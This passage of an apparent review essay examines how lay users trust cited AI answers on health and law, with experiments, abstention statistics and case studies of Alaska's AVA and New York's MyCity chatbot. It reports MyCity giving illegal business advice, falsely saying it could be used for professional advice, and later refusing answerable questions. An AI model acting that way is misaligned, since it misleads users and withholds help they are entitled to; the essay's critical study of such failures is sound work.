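The answers were one-sided, but the results don't show that anyone was misled, because Wong and colleagues didn't test what patients believed after reading them. They also wrote the searches to expose this problem and used GPT-4o, with spot checks, to label the answers. As the paper discusses, some people who ask about complications already know the benefits and want only what they asked for.

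Both products have changed since then, but in September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues still found more omissions than false statements in AI Overviews.

Adding the missing context could make answers harder to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten people without medical training rated answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that doctors rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the lay raters to understand. Ten lay raters are too few to be conclusive, but a summary that includes every qualification to protect novices may be too hard for them to follow.

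### Is ordinary search any better?

One objection to this argument is that ordinary search has the same fault. Someone who searches for why an operation is dangerous will get links to pages about its dangers, with or without an AI summary. Wong and colleagues accept that people often use search engines to look for information that confirms what they already believe, and that knowing more about health doesn't fully prevent this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* adds that search results are often fragmented and inconsistent, and can emphasize severe or unlikely conditions.

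The reply works for biased questions and one-sided selection, which affect both kinds of search, but less well for lost context. A person who opens a page about a disputed diagnosis may read that doctors dispute it, whereas a summary may have left that out. This advantage depends on people opening the page and reading far enough, which many may not do. Wong and colleagues consider a classic search engine better than the retrieval systems they tested, but they didn't compare the two with real users.

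The UK trial came closer to doing so. Its control group, most of whom searched the web themselves, named relevant conditions more often than people who used Command R+, which searched the web for them. That fits the view that a summary can leave people with a poorer understanding than the sources would. But the control group didn't choose better care. Many of its members also ended up on the NHS website, so their advantage may have come from one good source rather than from doing their own searching.

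The comparison is also becoming outdated. AI summaries were still uncommon in search engines when Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, but two years later Google showed one for almost every health question in Agnoli and colleagues' audit. Someone who looks up their symptoms instead of asking a chatbot will now usually see a retrieval-augmented answer before any links.

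## Why users often cannot tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones

Citations let readers check an answer, which is a safeguard for doctors and lawyers because they can often recognise a superseded guideline or an irrelevant statute. Novices usually can't, and may judge the answer by how well it reads and whether it has citations.

### What checking an answer involves

To check a cited claim, a reader has to open the source, understand it, judge whether it applies to their situation, and compare it with the claim. The warfarin patient whose assistant cites the old guideline on blood tests can open the page, understand it and see that it matches the answer. But the page may not mention the newer edition, so a patient who opened the link could end up more confident in the wrong answer than one who didn't.

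Legal sources are even harder to check. For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected advice from GPT-4o and UK lawyers on the same 18 questions. One question described a council that had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o cited two planning Acts from 1990, including section 106 of one of them, and advised the person to comply. The lawyer cited a 2015 order that limits a fence's height but not its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas.

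All of these laws exist. A lay reader could look up section 106 but might not realise that it has little to do with a garden fence, since it mainly concerns undertakings that developers give when they get planning permission. Nothing in GPT-4o's answer would lead the reader to the 2015 order.

Judging whether a law applies also requires knowing which facts matter. In a small test described in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the eight students without legal training included 68.1%, although the two groups' descriptions were similar in length.

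Checking takes time, too, and a novice gets less in return for it. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability $e$, a check would reveal the error with probability $d$, and acting on the error would cost $h$. Checking is worth its cost $c$ if

$$d\,e\,h>c.$$

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and a mistake costs £300. An expert who would notice nine out of ten errors gains £27 on average by checking. A novice who would notice only two out of ten gains £6, which may not be worth half an hour of reading, so a novice may reasonably skip checking for small decisions. If a mistake would cost £30,000, the novice's check is worth £600, and paying an expert to check may be worth much more.

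### How often people open the links

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so spending two minutes on each would take 19 minutes. The students hovered over its references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, more than for any other system. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references.

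Two larger experiments also recorded whether people looked at sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let people ask a chatbot anything they liked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people difficult factual questions and an AI answer to each. (This is not the Kim who led the study of medical retrieval.)

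| Study | People who saw sources | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students | Clicking on a ChatGPT reference | About 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 online participants | Moving the mouse over a citation, which showed the web address | 9.8% of answers |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | 308 online participants | Clicking on at least one source | 22% to 28% of questions |

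These click rates may underestimate how often people check answers to high-stakes questions, since nobody's health or savings depended on the answers. They may also overestimate checking in everyday use, because people in a study tend to be more careful than usual and the students had instructions to judge accuracy. Opening a page is only the start of a check, so the share of answers that people checked properly must have been lower than the share for which they clicked.

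*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined how Reddit users verify AI advice on real legal problems, and found that usually nobody verifies it before lay users act on it. The advice seemed credible because of its form. The paper adds that trusting the AI can help people cope with distress and persevere with a legal problem, but may also make them less critical of bad advice. People who post on Reddit are not typical of everyone with a legal dispute. Respondents in JUSTICE's British survey, for example, usually consulted several other sources.

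### How citations affect trust

Li and Aral conducted the largest experiment on citations and trust, in March and April 2024. They showed 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults, Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as vaccines, gun control and inflation. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what accompanied it. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the trust score was the average of these ratings, with bias reversed.

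Adding links raised the score by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect, though it was larger among people without a college degree. When Li and Aral replaced one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one, the score changed by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there the researchers found no sign that people noticed a bad link. On average, links added about six seconds to the time people spent on each answer, so most people can't have read the sources.

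This was a fairly mild test of bad citations, because a reader who opened one of the other links would have found nothing wrong. The researchers left two of the nine queries out of this comparison because Google's real answers already had faulty references. One of those answers recommended a regular vaccine booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended it for a much wider age range.

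A study by Ding and colleagues included a more extreme case, in which all of an answer's citations were irrelevant. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. It answered in up to three sentences, and the researchers added no citations, one or five. They found valid citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, and took irrelevant ones from other participants' questions. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single citation seems to have produced most of the increase in trust.

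After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so random citations still raised it by about 0.13 points.

Participants who noticed the irrelevant sources can explain only a small part of the difference. People checked about a tenth of the answers, and the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between the groups look more significant than they are. Li and Aral's result is firmer. They repeatedly reshuffled which participants counted as having seen links, and only 3% of the reshuffles produced an effect as large as the real one.

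People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not be why, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Participants who discovered that a citation was random did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. They may have treated it as an isolated mistake, whereas a professional might start checking everything.

### Warnings about uncertainty

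If novices can't judge the sources, the system could mark its less certain claims. Li and Aral tested this by colouring parts of the text. They told participants that orange meant Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and that green meant it had found similar content. The colouring lowered trust by 0.16 points on average.

Their paper concludes that such marks reduce trust whether the confidence they show is high or low, but no version used only green marks. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for answers with both colours. If between a third and a half of the coloured answers had only orange marks, the version with both colours would have changed trust by less than 0.05 points, and nearly all of the drop in trust would have come from the orange-only version.

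The marks are supposed to lower trust in doubtful claims, and the researchers had put the orange marks on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. More worryingly, people spent about five seconds less on the coloured answers than on plain ones. They trusted the text less but didn't examine it more closely, perhaps because these answers had no links to follow.

A warning may work better when the source is one click away. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that people checked the source 70% of the time when an answer began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% otherwise. The study had only six participants, so its result justifies only a larger test.

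### Lay judgements of medical and legal advice

Few experiments test how novices judge cited answers on professional subjects. The closest evidence comes from studies of answers without links, which readers must judge by the text alone.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. About 100 people with no medical training each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

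| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share who judged the answer valid** | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| **Trustworthiness (1–5)** | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| **Would follow the advice (1–5)** | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers did at least as well as the doctors' on every measure, though no difference was statistically significant. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the normal treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". To someone without medical training, GPT-3's answer could easily seem more balanced.

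Participants rated the accurate AI answers somewhat higher than the inaccurate ones, so they may have had some sense of quality. The gap may also understate what they could detect, because an answer counted as inaccurate even if most of the doctors judging it were only unsure about it. The doctors' own answers got low ratings partly because they were quick replies typed for a website, which participants found harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write more convincingly, so the remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

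Schneiders and colleagues found a similar preference for AI advice on legal questions. In their first experiment, 100 people in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. When people didn't know who had written it, they gave GPT-4o's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, the gap was smaller (7.08 and 6.82). Telling people who had written the advice removed the gap, mostly because the lawyers' ratings rose, and people did not mark down advice labelled as AI.

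A third group of 110 people tried to guess whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Their average score was 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The score is the probability that a person would rate a random lawyer's answer as more lawyer-like than a random AI answer. But recognising a lawyer's style is a different skill from recognising good legal advice. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the advice, so the experiments can't show whether people preferred worse advice.

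Some of GPT-4o's answers look weaker than the lawyers'. One person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o's answer repeated this name and described the section as a ban on obstructing the road. The lawyer suspected that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and that the offence was breaking a traffic order for that road. A lay reader would probably find GPT-4o's answer reassuring because it used the name in the question.

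It isn't clear which features of the text make AI advice attractive. The medical AI answers were easier to understand than the doctors', but the legal ones scored as harder to read than the lawyers' on a standard readability test based on word and sentence length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but didn't test this.

Even doctors are evidently influenced by knowing the source of an answer. Shekar and colleagues asked six doctors to rate the medical answers without telling them the source, and the doctors rated the AI's answers about as accurate as those from other doctors. Three other doctors, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers significantly lower, though some of the gap may reflect individual standards.

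### When users do catch errors

The evidence so far suggests that people trust citations without reading them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they measured people's final answers. Each of their 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

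The last column below measures how well people could tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. A score of 100 means they always could, and a score of about 0 means they couldn't at all.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
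| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The scores are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more natural than its right ones. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by six. In written comments, 45 participants said they answered differently from Theta when the sources contradicted it. But people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

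Explanations made people agree more often whether Theta was right or wrong. Adding one to an answer with sources raised agreement by 6.5 points when Theta was right and by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If a system is right with probability $q$, the explanation therefore produces more correct decisions overall when

$$6.5\,q>8.7\,(1-q),$$

which is true for any $q$ above about 57%. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would include the explanation in almost any useful system, even though users would then catch fewer of its errors. That could be a bad trade in medicine, where one missed error may do more harm than several needless doubts.

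People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can catch this error by comparing the two numbers, but to notice that a legal answer contradicts itself, they may need to know what the terms mean.

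The conditions also made it easier to catch errors by checking sources. The links all worked, were relevant and generally contained accurate information, and each question had a simple factual answer, so opening a source was often enough to reveal the mistake. If Theta had cited a superseded guideline that agreed with its wrong answer, the same check would have appeared to confirm that answer. As earlier sections described, real citations often fail to support their claims, and some real sources no longer apply.

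Other studies also suggest that people use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show Me the Evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-experts evaluated factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. They consistently relied on the evidence, whatever kind of explanation they saw and however certain the AI was. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that lets readers expand a citation in small steps, from an excerpt to the evidence in the sources that the excerpt cites. People using it wrote substantially better corrections of AI claims, with about as much effort as when they used a chatbot to question the papers.

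A system can also tell readers directly what is wrong with an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers, one of which was deliberately poor because it relied on the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the question. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing a truthful explanation of each answer's sources or gaps. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

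The five-point scale had a neutral option, so people didn't necessarily prefer the poor answer in the other 216 comparisons. They must have preferred it at first in at least 69 comparisons (23% of the total), because the explanations moved them from the poor answer to the better one in that many.

Only 21 crowd workers took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements, so the result may reflect the habits of a few people. The explanations were blunt, including a warning that the answer "has no traceable origin", yet people did not favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some participants preferred the poor answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored sources on questions of opinion, or relied on what they already knew.

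A product could give such warnings only if it could reliably detect faults in its own answers. Łajewska and Balog knew which answers were poor because they had introduced the faults themselves. An explanation that described a poor answer as reliable might mislead people just as effectively.

### Stated trust and what people do

Most of these experiments measured trust by asking people about it, which can give the opposite result from observing their behavior. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet they agreed with Theta less often. Researchers who collected only ratings might have concluded that sources make people more likely to accept errors.

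This may partly explain why Li and Aral seem to disagree with Kim, Vaughan and colleagues about whether citations are dangerous. Citations can make a wrong answer look better to everyone, but they can also help the minority who open them to see that it is wrong. Which effect matters more depends on how many people check and on whether the source would reveal the mistake. Novices with medical or legal questions are less likely to check than people in the test with Theta, and their sources are less likely to reveal the mistake.

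Ratings are also weak evidence that people are suspicious of AI. Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. The same text scored 0.04 points higher for trust when participants saw it labelled as an ordinary search result. A gap that large arose by chance in 27% of their reshuffles, so it may not be real. Even if it is, adding links to the AI answer raised trust by about twice as much. There is better evidence that people are more willing to share the ordinary result with a friend.

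Asking people what they would do is only slightly better than asking whom they trust, because their answer is still a prediction about their own behaviour. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) had 285 US adults rate their trust in financial advice separately from their intention to rely on it. In the experiment with AI financial advisers described earlier, people rated two advisers as equally knowledgeable about the stocks even though one could lead them to better choices. Participants in the UK medical trial often failed to use the chatbots' correct suggestions, so people sometimes reject good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

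The best evidence on real decisions comes from *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a month-long field experiment in healthcare. Patients got free access to a chatbot that offered personalised guidance on their symptoms before they saw a doctor. The decisions that followed shifted in the direction the chatbot had advised. The doctor could correct a mistake for these patients, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home doesn't get that second opinion.

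## Testing and restricting a system before novices use it

Novices miss many errors, so the operator has to catch them before users see the answers. It can withhold doubtful answers, show the evidence, ask for missing facts or refer people to a professional. Each measure has drawbacks for users, and the operator needs tests to judge whether the protection outweighs them.

### Answering fewer questions

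A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If people ask $N$ questions, the system answers $A$ of them, and $E$ of the answers are wrong, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{A}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E}{A}.$$

Suppose an assistant for questions about welfare benefits answers all 1,000 questions it receives and gets 120 wrong. The operator then sets a minimum confidence score, and the assistant declines the 200 questions that fall below it. (The figures are invented.)

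| | Answers everything | Declines 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | 100% | 80% |
| **Right answers** | 880 | 744 |
| **Wrong answers** | 120 | 56 |
| **Selective risk** | 12% | 7% |

Of the 200 people turned away because of the threshold, 64 would have received a wrong answer and 136 a right one. The threshold is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good (136/64 ≈ 2.1). That is probably true for a question about an appeal deadline and false for one about office opening hours.

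This calculation assumes that the people turned away are no worse off than before they asked. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*, a summary of a webinar for courts, points out that the realistic alternative to AI is often "no meaningful help at all". Other people who are turned away will ask a general chatbot instead. If that chatbot also got 64 of the 200 questions wrong, the threshold would have prevented no errors overall.

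A single score can hide the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, so the paper compares methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered.

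If the threshold leaves the answers themselves unchanged, their formula for selective risk becomes

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,d,$$

where $r_0$ is the error rate when the system answers everything, $c$ is the coverage, and $d$ is the share of declined questions that it would have got wrong. In the benefits example, $d$ is 64/200, or 32%, which gives 0.15 − 0.08 = 7%. If the assistant had declined 200 questions at random, $d$ would have been 12% and the risk would have stayed at 12%. An operator who wants to know $d$ has to grade the withheld answers too.

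Developers can also train a model to abstain, but training then sets its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and operators can't adjust it afterward. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models only to answer accurately and then applied an adjustable threshold. At the same coverage, average risk was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods of abstention training. They tested open models on general factual questions, so the size of the gain may differ for medical or legal advice. An adjustable threshold also lets an operator be stricter about drug doses than about opening hours.

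### How well systems choose what to decline

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that declining low-confidence scientific and biomedical questions often halved the error rate. But as a system declines more questions, the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided can rise quickly. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested a system on general questions with biased evidence. Declining the least certain 20% raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 52.6% to 62.0%, and declining half raised it to 78.0%. For every 1,000 questions, declining the first 200 would have avoided about 170 wrong answers and lost 30 right ones, while declining the next 300 would have avoided about 194 wrong answers and lost 106 right ones. A standard relevance score was a poor basis for declining, because misleading passages could also score as highly relevant.

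A system can also withhold a doubtful claim and keep the rest of the answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on the most important claims in medical answers. A simple threshold kept 98.7% of them, and 4.2% of the claims it kept lacked support. A fuller set of checks kept 96.2%, and 1.0% of those lacked support. These figures rely on approximate labels instead of expert grading, and a patient might still need one of the omitted claims.

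How a model searches affects whether it says that it lacks the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 models questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the collection's cut-off date. They counted a response as correct abstention only if the model said that it lacked the information. One model answered that copper horse armor did not exist and so would give no protection, although the game had since added it. A model could similarly tell a tenant who asks about a law passed last month that no such law exists.

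Thakur and colleagues found that a single search increased correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations compared with no search. Joren and colleagues had found that retrieved passages made models abstain less, but their questions were ones a model might be able to answer from its training. When Thakur and colleagues allowed up to two more searches, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Larger models were more accurate but no better at abstaining when they should. An operator who replaces a single search with an agent that can search repeatedly should therefore test abstention again.

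### Showing evidence, asking questions and handing over

An operator can display the exact sentence that supports each claim, so readers don't have to find it on a linked page. The evidence that this helps is indirect. For example, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources.

The displayed sentence takes time to read and can give false reassurance. Models in Nandula's test sometimes quoted the right line but reported the wrong number from it, and the claim about double mastectomies matched a source that went on to qualify it. It would therefore help to show any nearby qualification, the source's date and the place where the source applies.

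Asking for missing facts has better support, since Breda and colleagues' chatbots were more accurate when they interviewed users. But every question takes time, and some ask for information that people shouldn't share. On its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page, the Alaska Court System tells users not to give the chatbot any personal, private or financial information, although the right procedure after a death can depend on what the person owned. A system can limit both problems by asking only for facts that could change its answer. For example, it would need to know about the warfarin patient's history of stomach ulcers but probably not their postcode.

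A system can hand users over to a professional when a question is beyond it. The Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a draft for Colorado's courts, recommends actively connecting people to legal aid or court staff, because "a disclaimer is not an effective referral." Advice to seek help may not be enough in medicine either, since participants in the UK trial tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough, even after talking to a chatbot.

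Handing declined questions to staff increases their workload. If the benefits assistant passed on its 200 declined questions and each took 15 minutes, the operator would need 50 hours of staff time per 1,000 questions. Without that time, people would have to wait for an answer, which could make them miss a deadline.

### Separating search errors from writing errors

An overall error rate doesn't tell a developer what to repair. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the search had found the answer and whether the model's response followed the retrieved passages. They applied this method, RAG-X, to the Llama-3.1-8B system that had answered 71% of their preventive-care questions correctly. The percentages they report imply these counts for the 59 questions:

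| | Response followed the passages | Response did not follow the passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Search found the answer** | 29 (49.2%) | 5 (8.5%) |
| **Search missed the answer** | 20 (33.9%) | 5 (8.5%) |

The search missed the answer to 25 questions, while the model failed to use a retrieved answer five times, so improving the search would probably help more than rewriting the model's instructions. The top two passages often repeated each other, so returning more varied passages might also help.

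Sivakumar and colleagues call the 20 responses in the lower left of the table "lucky guesses", which overstates what they measured. A language model judged whether each response followed its passages, and the table doesn't show whether the response was correct. About 42 responses were correct overall, and the search had found the answer for only 34 questions, so at least eight correct responses came without a retrieved answer. The published figures don't show whether the true number is higher. Even eight is a reason for caution, because a model that fills gaps from memory may be wrong more often when a rule has just changed.

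### Checking the graders

Experts have to decide whether an answer is correct, complete and safe to act on. Ideally, at least two experts grade each answer without knowing which version of the system wrote it. Expert grading is slow, so developers often use a language model instead. In *DeclineCraft*, the automated grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on whether a model had abstained in 96% of 70 responses. Accuracy was harder to judge. On 30 answers, agreement corrected for chance was 0.66 between the automated graders and people, but only 0.42 among the people. When people disagree this much, matching one person's grades is weak evidence that an automated grader is reliable.

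Even a fairly good grader can distort the error rate. Suppose it flags a share $s$ of the wrong answers and a share $a$ of the right ones. If it flags a share $f$ of all answers, the true error rate is

$$e=\frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

If a grader flags 90% of wrong answers ($s$) and 5% of correct ones ($a$), and it flags 11% of all answers, the true error rate is about 7%. False alarms are a bigger problem when the errors are rare and harmful. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the same grader would flag about 59 answers, only nine of them harmful, and miss one harmful answer. Experts should therefore read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The sample also lets them estimate $s$ and $a$, which may change when the developers replace the model or the questions.

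### Testing the decisions people make

Operators also need to know how novices act on the system's answers, which expert grading doesn't measure. A suitable trial would randomly assign novices to the system or to the help they would otherwise use, give them realistic cases, and score their decisions, as Bean and colleagues did in the UK. Simulated users are no substitute for real participants, whose results they predicted poorly.

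Such a trial needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $p$ is the average success rate of the two groups and $\delta$ is the difference between them. In the UK trial, people chose the best option 43% of the time. Detecting an improvement to 50% would take about 810 people in each group if each made one decision. At the £2.25 that the UK researchers paid each participant, payments would total about £3,700, before the cost of recruitment and staff.

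Test participants should resemble future users. The Colorado draft recommends including people who have little English, low literacy or limited digital skills, and checking whether people in acute distress can use the tool. User testing can also reveal problems that accuracy scores don't measure. Early versions of Alaska's chatbot offered condolences to people dealing with an estate, and testers told the developers that they were tired of hearing them, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

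### What no errors in 300 questions means

Suppose experts grade 300 answers and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system gives no harmful answers to 300 test questions, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers at about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 100,000 people then each asked one question, the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 harmful answers. To rule out more than about ten per 100,000 with the same confidence, the operator would need 30,000 test answers, none of them harmful.

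The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask and that the graders catch every error. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions count as fewer than 300 independent questions, because a missing document could make all ten answers to one question wrong. After fixing the errors they find, developers need new questions for a fresh test.

### Alaska's probate assistant

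Alaska's courts spent more than a year testing a chatbot called AVA before they released it. AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built it with a grant from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit. Thomson Reuters describes it as a form of retrieval-augmented generation, and it draws on the court's self-help pages. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* adds that the court's legal team turned legal documents into pairs of questions and answers for the chatbot.

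This narrow collection didn't prevent false answers. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has no law school. Staff wrote 91 test questions, graded the answers for accuracy and clarity, and had LawDroid make corrections, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. Grading all 91 took too long, so they cut the set to 16 (15, according to the podcast). These included questions that AVA had answered wrongly, complicated ones and some that users would probably ask often.

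A short list like this is useful for checking whether a new model has brought back an old error, but it can't establish that the error rate is low. Even 16 correct answers to randomly chosen questions would be compatible with a true error rate of about 17%, and the staff chose these questions deliberately.

Staff time was the main constraint. Running twenty questions cost about 11 cents in one setup, but *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that such a project can easily take up 30% of each team member's time at first. The court had planned to finish in three months. It had also hoped the system would match the help its human facilitators give, but lowered that goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

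AVA opened to the public in January 2026. It covers only Alaskan probate, gives no advice on what to do in a particular case, and links each answer to the pages it used. The court tells users to check those pages, keeps transcripts, and may invite outside organisations to audit the answers. The case shows how much work careful testing takes, but NBC News's account gives no overall error rate, so we can't judge from it how reliable AVA is.

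### New York City's business chatbot

New York released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 with a much wider scope. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024, reporters tested it for The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). Its answers said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash, both of which were illegal. Ten staff members separately asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and all ten got the answer no, although the law requires most landlords to do so. The answers often had no links, so users had no source to check.

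New York City kept its chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). Days after the first report of its errors, it was still suggesting that employers could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). Microsoft said it was working with the city to ensure that answers were "grounded on the city's official documentation."

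By 2025, the chatbot was also declining questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the city's own review, in which the chatbot gave no answer to 23 of 48 such questions. Small changes in wording could affect the reply, and the chatbot gave no useful answer about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could particularly disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

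The city and the auditors also disagreed about how to count errors:

- **Accuracy.** The city claimed more than 95%. It had divided by the number of prompts recorded in one category instead of the number of questions asked. Using all questions, the auditors got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.
- **Dissatisfaction.** Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 were unhappy (71%). The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied.

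Neither dissatisfaction figure is a good estimate of the error rate. Unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, and a business owner who gets a convincing wrong answer has no reason to complain.

In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

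### What courts and auditors ask for

The Comptroller recommended structured testing for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The city replied that it already did this, but it supplied only a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence.

Colorado's draft is more specific. It recommends that a legal tool for people without lawyers should:

- trace every legal claim to a verified and dated source, and never rely on the model's training alone
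- check that each citation exists and supports the claim before the user sees it
- check that it has enough facts before answering
- remove content that nobody has reviewed in time
- have lawyers review a sample of answers, with larger samples for matters such as evictions
- track whether its answers lead to lost cases or harmful decisions, where feasible.

These subcommittee proposals are not binding, and the draft offers no trial evidence that they work. Removing unreviewed pages would address the outdated guidance that misled models in earlier tests, but it would reduce coverage whenever reviewers fell behind. According to the draft, a tool with safeguards such as compulsory accounts and long intake forms will lose users to ChatGPT, even if its answers are more accurate.
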